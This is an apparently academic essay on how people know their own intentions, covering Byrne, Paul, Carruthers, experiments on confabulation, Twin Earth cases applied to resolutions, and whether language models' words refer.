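Byrne's account of intention grew out of his account of belief. A woman who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining can then infer that she believes it is raining. This second conclusion is bound to be true, because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing the premise. It still looks like terrible reasoning, since the weather is not evidence about her mind. The method works even if the premise is false or silly. In an example that Byrne takes from André Gallois, a man believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so, and he can still learn in this way that he believes it.

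Byrne looked for a similar rule for intention. He first tried "This is the best option, so I intend to do it", and rejected it. A man may know that there is everything to be said for going to a dinner party and be too listless to go. Someone mixing a drink may think it makes no difference whether the vodka or the orange juice goes in first, yet know that she intends to start with the vodka. Byrne then proposed a different rule:

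1. I will do X.
2. So I intend to do X.

Byrne thinks it unlikely that the inference runs the other way, from the intention to the prediction, because people are more confident about their plans than their records justify. Once the man has decided to go to the party, he believes that he will. An observer who knew how often he had failed to turn up to parties would not draw that conclusion from his intention.

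The rule of inferring "I intend to do X" from "I will do X" needs exceptions. A student who has skipped the lectures believes that she will fail the exam, but she does not intend to fail. A bomber pilot who means to destroy a factory may be sure that the raid will also kill civilians nearby, but deny that he intends to kill them. A marathon runner knows that she will wear down her sneakers, but she does not intend to. Byrne considered changing the premise to "I will intentionally do X", but people can intend to do things unintentionally. For example, someone might intend to trip by accident, and set off down the street looking at the sky.

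Byrne's solution draws on Anscombe's idea that people know what they intend to do without observation. The student, the pilot and the runner all have evidence for their predictions. Byrne therefore says that people do not apply the rule when they think their belief about what they will do rests on good evidence. So a novelist who expects to finish her book only because she has counted the remaining chapters will not conclude that she intends to finish it.

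This would explain why people's access to their intentions is both privileged and peculiar, in Byrne's terms. The rule usually gives the right answer, but only when people apply it to themselves. Someone who knows that André is about to step on an ant would almost certainly be wrong to conclude that he intends to.

### Predictions that are not intentions

*Intention* (2015), an MIT seminar handout, sets out several of Paul's objections to this account. One is that the exception for side effects is circular. The runner's evidence that she will wear down her sneakers seems to be that she intends to run and that running wears them down. If so, she must know what she intends before she can tell that the exception applies. Byrne can answer that the runner's evidence could simply be that she will run, which is a fact about the future that she can use without thinking about her intentions.

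A harder objection to answer involves an anxious man who is convinced that he will trip and fall, but admits he has no evidence for it. If he followed Byrne's rule, he would conclude that he intends to fall. Paul also points out that people often say "I intend to" when they are not prepared to say "I will", as in "I intend to get gas on my way home, although I might forget". Someone who says this lacks the belief that Byrne's rule starts from. Byrne claims only that people typically believe they will do what they intend, so his rule might still explain how they know their more confident intentions. But it gives little help to the novelist who wonders whether she really intends to finish, because hers is not a typical case.

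Peacocke objects more generally that Byrne's approach explains how people know the content of an attitude but not which attitude it is. Suppose the thought "My son will never be good at math" pops into a parent's head. The parent may be troubled and wonder whether it is a real belief or just a possibility that came to mind. Similarly, "I'll finish the book this year" might run through the novelist's head as a belief or as a pleasant fantasy. Byrne can reply that if she reasons from it, she believes it, and that she does not have to check this first. That would make her conclusion reliable, but if she wondered whether she believed it, she would have no way to answer.

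Byrne's main argument for extending his approach to every kind of mental state is that it is economical, because it uses only abilities people already need to think about the world. If people had a separate faculty for detecting their intentions, we would expect to find someone who had lost it. She would reason normally but have to work out her own intentions the way she works out other people's. Nobody like this seems to exist. Baker, in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, argues that Byrne can extend his account to intention only by taking on commitments that make it less economical. Roche (2013), in *Self-Knowledge – A Defense of an Extrospective Account*, casts doubt on arguments that rely on the absence of such cases. A person who lacked the faculty could interpret herself instead, and her extra mistakes would probably go unnoticed. Interpreting herself also would not have to feel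 like interpreting someone else.

### Paul on actions and decisions

Paul (2009), in *How We Know What We're Doing*, used the inference that Byrne rejected, from intention to action. She denied that intentions are beliefs, or that they always involve believing that one will succeed. She wanted to explain how people can know without observation what they are doing, and proposed that they infer it from what they intend. When Anscombe opens the window, her reasoning would go roughly like this:

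1. I intend to open the window.
2. In circumstances like these, if I intend to open the window, I am opening it.
3. So I am opening the window.

Anscombe is entitled to the second step only if she knows that she can open windows, that nothing is in the way and that she generally does what she intends. Paul thinks people can make such inferences quickly and unconsciously, which would explain why the knowledge seems immediate. Her account also explains why the shopper who has picked up margarine wrongly thinks he is buying butter, since in his case the second step is false.

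In *Alienation or Regress*, Piñeros Glasscock (2020) objects that this view turns agents into spectators of their own actions. A woman called Moria, for example, writes her plans in a diary and never departs from them. When someone asks about her day, she reads "After lunch, I shall go to the gym" and concludes from her perfect record that she will go. She knows this in the way she might know that a fire will warm the room, and she leaves out that going is still up to her. She could avoid this problem by basing her conclusion on the assumption that she will carry out her intention. But then she has to know that she will carry it out, and if she infers that too, the problem returns. The objection is persuasive about promises, since a friend who checked his own record before saying whether he would come would seem to be avoiding the question, but it is less persuasive about diets, where a person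 who ignores her record is fooling herself.

Paul's inference begins with knowledge of an intention, so it can't explain where that knowledge comes from. According to the MIT handout, Paul says that people usually get this knowledge from their decisions. A decision happens at a particular time, while an intention is a lasting state that tends to produce action. A woman may commit herself to taking a job by saying to herself "I'll take the job". This decision is good evidence that she now intends to take it, and normally only she knows that she has made it. Her habits and her beliefs about what she ought to do can also be evidence of what she intends.

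Like Moran and Antonia Peacocke, Paul gives decisions a large role, but she allows that a decision may fail to produce an intention. The man who resolves every January to learn Italian has just decided to learn it, which is evidence that he intends to, but he has made the same decision for years and done nothing, which is evidence that he doesn't. Paul thinks that such a record can outweigh the decision. Her account is more realistic on this point than the view that deciding is always enough, and it explains why the man might reasonably be unsure whether he intends to learn Italian.

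### Carruthers on reading one's own mind

Carruthers thinks that people have no direct access to their decisions. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, summarizes Carruthers's theory as the claim that people know their own minds by using the same capacities they use to know other minds. These capacities work on sensory information. When a woman interprets a colleague, she relies on what he says and does and on his situation. When she interprets herself, she can use the same kinds of evidence, along with her feelings, mental images and inner speech. Carruthers allows that she has direct access to these sensory states, but not to the beliefs, decisions and intentions behind them.

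Ryle had a similar view, and Boghossian objected that people know a thought as soon as it occurs to them, before it has affected their behavior. Carruthers has an answer that Ryle lacked. On his account, a woman who thinks that lousy composers sometimes write great arias may hear herself say it in her head, and she then interprets the sentence so quickly that she does not notice doing it.

Carruthers argues against the natural reply that saying "I'll take the job" in one's head can simply be the decision. Vierkant examines his argument in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?* To acquire an intention, a person has to settle the question of what to do, and Carruthers holds that a sentence in inner speech does not settle this by itself. The woman has to take the sentence as expressing a decision, and it will affect what she does only if she also wants to do what she thinks she has decided.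 He concludes that whatever settles the question is unconscious, and that the sentence is at best evidence of it.

This argument seems too demanding. When a bride says "I do", her words marry her only because there is a law of marriage and other people respect it, but she still gets married by saying them. Similarly, people could commit themselves by what they say in their heads, as Paul suggests, even if the words depend on further attitudes for their effect. Carruthers has a stronger argument from experiments in which people seem to confabulate, sincerely giving a false account of themselves without realizing that they are making it up. He argues that if people normally had direct access to their attitudes, they ought to notice when they are only guessing.

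### Stockings and faces

In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table in a store and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In a similar study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favored the right-hand end. None of the shoppers mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often rely on common beliefs about plausible causes instead of observing what actually influenced them.

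Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this interpretation in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. Shoppers probably looked along the row from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. Position would then matter only because it determined which pair they saw last. If a shopper preferred the last pair because it seemed softest when she got to it, she may have been right about the immediate cause of her choice and unaware only of an earlier one. Either way, the shoppers knew which pair they had picked, and the experiment tested whether they knew what caused that choice.

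Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a more surprising kind of error, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than about 26 percent. Some people gave reasons that could not have influenced their choice. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

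The same group later swapped jams and teas in a supermarket, and shoppers again missed most of the swaps. In a study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), however, an interviewer helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen before asking for their reasons. Those participants noticed about 80 percent of the swaps, compared with about a third without this help. So people may be able to learn more about their choices than they usually do, although their need for help suggests that their first answers are often reconstructions.

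Choice blindness concerns a person's reasons for a choice and her memory of making it a few seconds earlier. On Anscombe's test, a person expresses an intention if she can answer "Why?" with a reason for acting. Choice blindness also raises a difficulty for this test, because people can fluently answer "Why?" about a choice they never made.

In another study, Hall, Johansson and colleagues came closer to testing intentions. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, they asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left from the right. They then secretly changed some of the answers to favor the other side and asked people to explain them. People noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes. When asked again about their voting intentions, up to 48 percent were willing to consider switching sides. These voters could still have known what they intended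 when they were first asked. A voter who comes to believe that she agrees with the left on taxes has a new reason to vote for the left, and she may change her mind.

### Who stopped the pointer?

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) tested whether people can be wrong about having done something intentionally. In their experiment, 51 students each sat opposite another person who posed as a fellow participant but worked for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a pointer around a screen covered with pictures of small objects. They stopped the pointer about every thirty seconds, and the student rated each stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop".

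Through headphones, the student sometimes heard the name of an object on the screen, such as "swan". On four occasions, the researchers' assistant had secret instructions to stop the pointer on that object. The average rating was roughly 45 out of 100 when the student heard the word thirty seconds before the stop or one second after it, and about 60 when the student heard it five seconds or one second before. When the assistant did not force a stop, hearing an object's name did not bring the pointer any closer to the object, which suggests that students did not simply aim for the objects they heard named.

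Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have willed an action when a suitable thought comes just before it and there is no obvious other cause. In later experiments, Henk Aarts and colleagues found that people were more likely to feel they had produced the result of an action if they had been shown that result in advance. But the ratings of around 60 in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment do not show that students were convinced they had made the stops, and the students really were moving the pointer together with someone else. The experiment mainly tested the sense of having acted. A student who wrongly thinks she helped to stop the pointer on the swan is mistaken about who controlled the pointer and about what she intended a few seconds earlier, but she may still know what she intends to do next.

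### Getting a Coke

The most direct evidence about intentions comes from a few patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them, known as P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere received a snow scene. When they asked him to pick matching pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel matched the snow scene, which his left hemisphere had not received. P.S. explained the shovel without hesitation, saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

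This is another mistake about the reason for a choice, but a similar case involves an intention. When Gazzaniga flashed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient got up to leave. When asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. Carruthers gives this case great weight because the man seems to have invented his intention to explain his behavior, and he reported it as confidently as anyone else would.

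The man was probably wrong about why he stood up, but he may have been right that he intended to get a Coke when he answered, since he could have formed that intention as he spoke, after finding himself on his feet. To show that he had no such intention, the researchers would have had to see what he did next, for example whether he looked puzzled when somebody handed him a Coke.

Split-brain patients are also few and unusual, and researchers still disagree about how divided their minds are. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report the presence and position of shapes anywhere in view, aloud or with either hand, but could not compare shapes on opposite sides. These results make it less safe to assume that the half of the brain that controls speech has no information about what the other half is doing, though they do not remove the evidence of confabulation.

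### Past causes and present intentions

Critics of Carruthers can accept that people confabulate but deny that this shows much about their knowledge of their present intentions. The shopper who cannot explain her preference still knows that she is about to take the right-hand pair to the till. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that a person knows more than observers do about his own emotions, evaluations and plans, and limited their conclusion to the processes that produce them.

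Carruthers can reply that false reports feel the same as true ones to the people who make them, so it is simplest to suppose that people arrive at both in the same way. But people might also have two methods, a direct one that they normally use and an interpretive one that they use when the direct one fails. The surgery had cut off P.S.'s direct access to the reason for his left hand's choice, so it is not surprising that he interpreted himself. It does not follow that the shopper has to interpret herself to find out whether she is going to buy the stockings.

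A better test would compare people's reports of their current intentions with independent evidence of those intentions. This is difficult because the usual evidence is what they do later, and they may forget or change their minds in the meantime. None of these experiments overcomes this difficulty, but they do show that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right about her motives. If the novelist says that she is finishing her book because she promised her daughter, and her friends think she is doing it to outshine her sister, her friends could be right about her motive even if she is right that she intends to finish the book.

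These mistakes have nothing to do with how people's surroundings fix the contents of their thoughts. The shoppers and the people looking at photographs had ordinary concepts of stockings and faces, and their environment had not been switched. Even if their concepts had depended only on what was in their heads, they would still have been wrong about why they chose as they did, so individualists have to explain the experiments as much as externalists do. The experiments also don't count against Burge's guarantee. A shopper who judges "I am thinking that these stockings are soft" must be thinking that, even if she doesn't know that she prefers them because they were at the end of the row.

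## Whether an agent can know its aim when it cannot tell its concept from a twin

Unlike the people in these experiments, who were wrong about their motives while their concepts stayed the same, Oscar may remain determined while his concepts change. If he intends to drink water and someone moves him to Twin Earth, he could be right that he has an intention but unable to say what would fulfil it. Philosophers have mostly discussed knowledge of content and knowledge of intention separately. The slow-switching cases are about beliefs and memories, while the debate about practical knowledge is about people who understand the concepts in their intentions.

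### A desire for a diamond

Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, comes close to combining the two with an example about a desire. A man longs for a three-carat diamond. He buys one and keeps it in a glass case, until a thief replaces it with a zircon that the man cannot tell from the original. From then on, a zircon causes him to think "diamond" when he looks at the case. Boghossian had suggested that the content of a thought depends on what typically causes the perceptions behind thoughts of that kind. If so, the man's desire would in time become a desire for a zircon, and the stone in the case would satisfy it. Moya finds this plainly wrong. The man still wants a diamond and knows that he does, but he is wrong to believe that he has one.

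Andreas Kemmerling objected that the man's community might be keeping the meaning of "diamond" fixed, since everyone around him still uses it for diamonds. Moya therefore supposes that the man has just moved to a country where, unknown to him, English speakers use "diamond" for zircons and "zircon" for diamonds. Experts there would agree that he owns a "diamond", but Moya thinks he defers to them only on the assumption that they mean what people at home mean. If he found out about the difference in usage but not about the theft, he would start telling people that he owned a wonderful "zircon", changing the word so that he could go on saying the same thing.

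Moya concludes that the meaning of a word depends on the samples with which a person learned it, so Oscar still thinks about water after moving to Twin Earth. This is more convincing for the diamond example than for Oscar's forty years on Twin Earth, during which he might teach his children the word "water" by pointing at twin water. Moya allows that if Oscar had moved while he was still learning the word, it would have come to cover both liquids. But it isn't obvious when people stop learning what a word applies to.

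### Nothing but water for a year

An intention can last for months, so a switch can happen partway through. On New Year's Day, on Earth, Oscar resolves to drink only water for a year. At the end of January, secret agents move him to Twin Earth in his sleep. He turns down gin, coffee and orange juice for eleven more months, and on New Year's Eve he says, "I kept my resolution."

Externalists can agree that on New Year's Day he intended to drink water, because he had only ever lived on Earth, and that drinking a glass of XYZ would not have fulfilled that intention. They disagree about what happened to his intention afterwards. Burge, Ludlow and Falvey developed their accounts for beliefs and memories, but each account also has consequences for a resolution like his.

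If memory preserves content, as Burge thinks, then Oscar's resolution plausibly keeps its content too. The case may even be stronger for resolutions than for beliefs, because a resolution is meant to hold someone later to what he decided earlier. On this view, Oscar broke his resolution with his first glass on Twin Earth and kept breaking it for eleven months. He is right about what he resolved to do but wrong to think that he did it.

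Oscar does no better if content shifts, as Ludlow thinks it does. By December, his word "water" expresses a concept of twin water, and he seems to remember resolving to drink nothing but twin water for a year, though he never made that resolution. In January, before the agents came for him, he drank H2O and no twin water, so he had already failed to do what he now seems to remember resolving to do.

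Even if we instead judge each glass by what Oscar intended when he drank it, he failed for part of the year. He succeeded in January, when he intended to drink water, and in December, when he intended to drink twin water. But externalists hold that content changes slowly, so for some time after the move he still intended to drink water while drinking twin water. He would have done what he intended at every moment only if his concept had changed overnight, and even then no single intention would have lasted the whole year.

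Oscar fares better on Falvey's account. If his concept has merged and now covers both liquids, he is right when he says in December, "I have drunk nothing but water all year," but wrong if he adds that this is what he resolved to do, because he did not yet have the merged concept when he made the resolution. Falvey reached the same conclusion about Gloria's day at the beach.

On all three accounts, then, Oscar did not do for a whole year what he decided to do on New Year's Day. He is mistaken about what he drank if content is preserved, about what he resolved if his concept has merged, and about both if content has shifted.

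Oscar could protest that he meant to give up gin and coffee, and did. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue that a desire can demand more than the words that report it. Millie wants to drink milk, for example, but spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire. Oscar's protest requires the opposite, a resolution that demands less than its wording. He may have made such a resolution. If he would have said on New Year's Day that any drink without alcohol, caffeine or sugar would do, he was using "water" loosely. Otherwise he has gained the benefit he hoped for without keeping his resolution, like a man who resolves to walk to work for the exercise and then cycles.

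### Three men at the sink

Three versions of Oscar each fill a glass in December and think, "I'm sticking to water." The first has never left Earth. The second is on Twin Earth and doesn't know it. The third is also on Twin Earth and has just learned that someone once moved him between the planets. Like Goldberg's informed traveler, he doesn't know when it happened or which planet he is on now. The table shows where each man stands on the four questions an agent can ask, given Burge's view of self-knowledge and the assumption that all three men's thoughts and resolutions still concern water.

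| Question | Never moved | Moved but unaware | Moved and informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is my thought about? | Knows that it is about water | Knows this in Burge's sense, but could not tell it from a thought about twin water | Knows this in Burge's sense, but cannot say whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ |
| What kind of state is it? | Knows that he is settled on drinking only water | Knows this equally well | Knows this too, unless the news makes him reconsider |
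| What would fulfil my aim? | Says "water", and picks the right liquid | Says "water", but picks twin water | Says "what I resolved to drink", but cannot pick it out |
| What am I now doing? | Keeping his resolution, as he thinks | Breaking it, though he thinks he is keeping it | Breaking it, but unsure whether he is |

The first man could not tell water from twin water either. He is right about what is in his glass because nobody has put anything else in his pipes, and if knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives, he also knows what is in it. The second man is just as confident, but his confidence is misplaced. Although the third has lost his confidence, he can have the liquid tested or make a new resolution to drink only what comes out of this tap. He would know what would fulfil the new resolution, though he would no longer be trying to keep the old one.

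### Aims that depend on other people's words

Burge's argument about arthritis covers other attitudes as well as beliefs. MIT course notes quote his conclusion that, in the other community, the patient lacks some and probably all of the attitudes that people commonly report with the word "arthritis". If so, what he intends can also depend on how other people use the word.

Suppose that before he sees his doctor, the patient intends to treat the arthritis in his thigh, and he rubs in an ointment that cures the ailment there. His movements, the ointment and the relief are the same in both communities, but he does what he set out to do only in the one where "arthritis" covers that ailment. In ours he could not have done it, because there is no arthritis in his thigh to treat.

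On Burge's view, the patient can know what he is aiming at without being able to explicate it. But he doesn't know that he cannot succeed. Individualists must say that the corrected patient is wrong about his earlier thought. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, they cannot explain this error by his ignorance of his surroundings, whereas externalists can explain a switched person's errors that way. Some defenders of individualism, such as Akeel Bilgrami, reply that people who accept such corrections conclude only that they had been speaking in a way that was bad for communication, not that they had believed something false.

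This reply is more plausible for intentions than for beliefs. The patient wants to get rid of a particular pain that he can point to. That aim explains where he puts the ointment, and he can tell when he has achieved it. If the doctor told him that nobody can treat arthritis in a thigh, he could reasonably answer, "Well, whatever it was, it's gone." He probably had two aims, one that he expressed with a public word he half understood and another that he could have expressed by pointing. He achieved only the second.

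A gardener who cannot tell an elm from a beech might have either of two aims. She may intend to plant an elm, or to plant whatever the experts call "elm". Suppose she makes her plan in spring, botanists swap the two names in summer, and in autumn she plants a tree newly labelled "elm". The tree is a beech, so she has achieved the second aim but not the first. If she had the second aim, she could know it completely without being able to recognize an elm, because the word is part of what she intends. Most people who defer to experts have the first aim. They rely on experts to tell them which trees are elms, but they don't think that the experts' label makes a tree an elm. We might suspect that someone with this aim knows only its wording.

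Horowitz and Jacobson (2010) offer a way to answer this suspicion in *Externalism and the Resolution of Self-Knowledge*. Someone who would express a belief by saying "It's raining" would, if nothing has gone wrong, report it by saying "I believe that it's raining", not "I believe that it's snowing". They argue that people's knowledge of their own beliefs is never more fine-grained than this, whether or not externalism is true, unless beliefs have contents that nobody could put into words. Their point is about beliefs, but it seems to hold for plans too. The gardener will report that she intends to plant an elm, not that she intends to plant a beech. A botanist with the same intention would report it in the same words, although he knows far more about elms.

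Matching words may still be of little use to a speaker who has no idea how to use them. For an aim, the words must be able to lead a person to the right thing. A man sent by his wife to buy galangal may not know whether it is a root or a cheese. He can still buy some by asking the grocer, and he can complain if he later learns that the grocer sold him ginger. He knows his aim well enough to carry it out with help. Oscar could normally rely on other people in the same way, but on Twin Earth his neighbors will direct him to the wrong liquid.

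### Knowing the narrow content of an aim

One could say instead that Oscar does know his aim, because he knows its narrow content, the part that depends only on his internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* counts intentions and wishes among the states that have content, but notes that it is controversial whether any content is narrow.

In *Narrow Content and Representation*, Jackson defends narrow content with the example of two duplicates, each of whom believes there is an apple on his own head. An apple would have to be in a different place to make each man's belief true, but Jackson thinks the beliefs have the same content, because each man takes the region just above him to contain an apple. He means his account to apply to desires too, which represent how people would like things to be.

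Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, gives a more exact version using centered worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them. In each centered world, the narrow content of Oscar's concept of water picks out roughly the clear, drinkable liquid in the seas and lakes around the marked person, which is H2O if that person is on Earth and XYZ if he is on Twin Earth. If someone cannot tell elms from beeches, the narrow content of her concept of an elm picks out roughly whatever people around the marked person call "elm".

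Chalmers argues that narrow content explains what people do. When he and his twin each think that a pot needs more "water", both go to the sink, although one is thinking about water and the other about twin water. If his trousers catch fire, he and an onlooker may have beliefs with the same ordinary content, that Chalmers's trousers are on fire now, but he might jump into a river while the onlooker sits still. Chalmers accepts that Oscar searches for water and Twin Oscar for twin water but argues, following Fodor, that this difference affects only how we classify their searches, not what causes them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some externalists reply that people's relations to distant things may still affect their behavior indirectly.

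Narrow content could explain why Oscar never hesitated at the sink in eleven months, since nothing inside him changed when he moved. But it does not by itself fix what would fulfil his aim, because Twin Oscar's resolution to drink only "water" has the same narrow content, but a different liquid would fulfil it. Chalmers can answer that narrow content and the person's location together do fix it. A traveler who sets an alarm for seven o'clock local time knows what she has set, even if she has slept through a flight and cannot say how many hours are left because she doesn't know where she is.

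This answer works for a person who stays on one planet, but Oscar's resolution covers a year he spent on two planets. If the marked person is Oscar on New Year's Day, "water" picks out H2O, and he broke his resolution. If the mark moves with him from day to day, "water" may seem to pick out whichever liquid is around him at the time, in which case he kept his resolution. The traveler's alarm would be similarly ambiguous if she had not chosen between the time in the city she was leaving and the time where she would wake up.

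Chalmers warns that descriptions like "the liquid around the marked person" only approximate narrow content, which depends on what Oscar should conclude about water when he considers a full description of his situation. If someone told him the whole story, he might well conclude that he had been drinking something other than water since February. That conclusion would settle whether he kept his resolution, but he does not know it on New Year's Eve because nobody has told him. If he knows the narrow content of his aim, he knows only how the answer depends on facts he has not learned.

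### Recognizing that one has succeeded

Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the standard view, on which a desire that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so, whether or not the person notices. A person who could not notice might still know what she wanted. If the man in Moya's example had to be able to tell diamonds from zircons to know what he wanted, very few people who buy an engagement ring would know what they were looking for. Similarly, a woman can know that she intends her will to provide for her grandchildren, though she will not live to see whether it does.

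On the other hand, a man who would accept anything as galangal, and would not think to ask anyone, hardly knows what he is shopping for. Knowing an aim seems to require being able to recognize some failures, or to find someone who can, but not to detect every imitation. Oscar meets this standard because he knew that gin would not do.

Moya sets a stricter standard for knowing one's thoughts, on which people must at least not take thoughts about water and thoughts about twin water to have the same content. They don't have to be able to tell the liquids apart. Moya thinks Oscar keeps his old concept, so on this view Oscar can meet this standard too, even while he drinks the wrong liquid. If his concept had shifted, he would confuse his thoughts as well as the liquids.

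In one sense, recognizing what would fulfil an aim is too easy. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact in language. Likewise, anyone who can say "I intend to drink water" can say that drinking water would fulfil the intention. P. M. S. Hacker thinks that Wittgenstein's remarks provide a basis for resolving the puzzles about how mental states can be about things. Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, argues that they provide no solution. Oscar's case seems to support Crane, because Oscar and Twin Oscar can both say truly that drinking "water" would fulfil their intention, but neither can tell from the words which liquid that is.

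An intention may also demand more than a desire with the same content. Kissine, discussing the philosopher John Searle, explains that for a desire, unlike an intention, how it comes to be satisfied has no bearing on whether it is satisfied. If Oscar had spent the year on Earth in a prison with only water to drink, he would have got his wish to drink nothing else, but it would be odd to say that he had carried out his resolution. To know that he had carried it out, he would have to know something about why he drank what he did, and the experiments on confabulation suggest that people are often wrong about why they act as they do.

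Explication seems less important than recognition. People kept and broke resolutions to drink only water long before anyone could say that water was H2O. The arthritis patient could have his plan and report it without a better explication, though he needed one to find out that the plan could not succeed. Explication is also not always enough, since Goldberg's informed traveler can explicate both concepts and still cannot say which liquid she intends to drink.

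### Being sure of the intention but not of its content

The informed Oscar can no longer say which liquid he resolved to drink, but he can insist that he was serious. He made a decision and turned down gin because of it. If people know their intentions by deciding, as Moran and Peacocke think, he can know this one, because he did not have to tell the two liquids apart to decide to drink only "water".

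Oscar can have authority about whether he intends something despite some ignorance of what he intends, as long as the possibilities he cannot tell apart would lead him to do nearly the same things. One might object that someone who is settled on doing something must have some idea of what to do. If a friend offers Oscar a jug labeled "H2O" and another labeled "XYZ", his resolution does not help him choose between them. But it gives him a reason to refuse coffee, and he can act on it in almost every situation he is likely to meet. If he instead remembered making a New Year's resolution but not whether it was about water, Italian or walking to work, he would know that he had once been settled on something, but he could hardly be settled on it now.

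Moya thinks that externalists cannot accept even a limited dependence of self-knowledge on facts about the world. Moya's argument is that if mistakes about their surroundings could make people wrong about what they believe, they would have to check that their beliefs about the world were true before they could know what those beliefs were. But they could not check the beliefs without already knowing what the beliefs were. People seem to need less knowledge of a belief to check it than this argument assumes. The informed Oscar doesn't know which liquid his thoughts are about, but he knows enough about them to take a sample of what he has been drinking to a chemist.

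He may also be ignorant of his reasons. Sorgiovanni (2015) argues in a doctoral thesis that, given Burge's views about content, slow switching can undermine people's knowledge of their own reasons for belief. If so, it could presumably also undermine their knowledge of their reasons for acting. Suppose Oscar made his resolution because his doctor on Earth told him that water was good for his kidneys. When someone asks him in December why he is turning down a gin, he may answer, "Because water is better for me." If "water" now expresses a concept of twin water, he is not repeating what his doctor told him, and he has no evidence from Earth that XYZ is good for anyone's kidneys.

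## Whether a language model's words and aims get their content from training

Oscar acquired his concept of water by drinking it, washing in it and talking about it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such contact with water. Some models also process images, but philosophers have mostly discussed those that learn from text alone. If such a model's word "water" is about water, it must be connected to water through the people who wrote the text.

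Engineers train a language model in two main phases, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). In the first phase, the model receives the beginning of an existing text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Given "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", for instance, it should assign a very high probability to "way". An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further adjustments make the kinds of responses they rated highly more likely. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

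### Words with a history

Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to leave tracks that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a logic student called Luke sends a friend the same sentence. In Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's word "Peano" refers to the mathematician because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

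A model trained on the sentence that Luke read would have a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience is no reason to deny that its words refer. Whether they refer depends on whether the model belongs, as Luke does, to a community that uses the words, and they leave this open. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and can only read and send messages on a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy could learn to refer to Peano. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out and means something by his messages. His case shows that contact through text can be enough for someone with a mind to refer to things, but it is less clear what it shows about a model.

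Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also uses Kripke's account of names to argue that models' words refer. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that this strategy is needlessly controversial. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the separate difficulty that a word's history may connect it to something in the world without explaining how that connection guides what the model does. Fodor and McGinn made a similar complaint about Twin Earth.

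Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that theories of reference have been modelled too closely on human beings, and that reference does not require attitudes. In 2021 they proposed that a system's word can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system received about it in training. On this view, a model's word "Peano" could refer to Peano even if the model had no beliefs or intentions.

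### Borrowing a word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words get their meaning on a given occasion partly from the speaker's intentions, and that models lack the right intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners assume she means the cricket bat. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about.

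They apply the same idea to borrowed names. Kripke held that someone who learns a name from another person must intend to use it for the same thing. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when he calls the aardvark. Externalists can accept this condition, because the man could intend to use the name as others do without knowing anything about Napoleon. He also does not have to think about language, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, which a child could have. For example, Sita's thought about a flying mammal must explain why she says "bat".

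On this view, whether a model's words have content depends on whether it has intentions, whereas in Oscar's case these were separate questions. If a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use it as others do, a system without intentions cannot borrow it. If such a system produced the sentence "I intend to help you", the sentence would have no content, so the system would not be making a claim about its aims, even a false one.

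Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference might require a lightweight intention to use words in line with their history in a community. This is a semantic intention, like the informed traveler's intention to keep using "water" as before. It concerns the word, so a speaker could have it without already being able to think about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not decide whether models can have such an intention.

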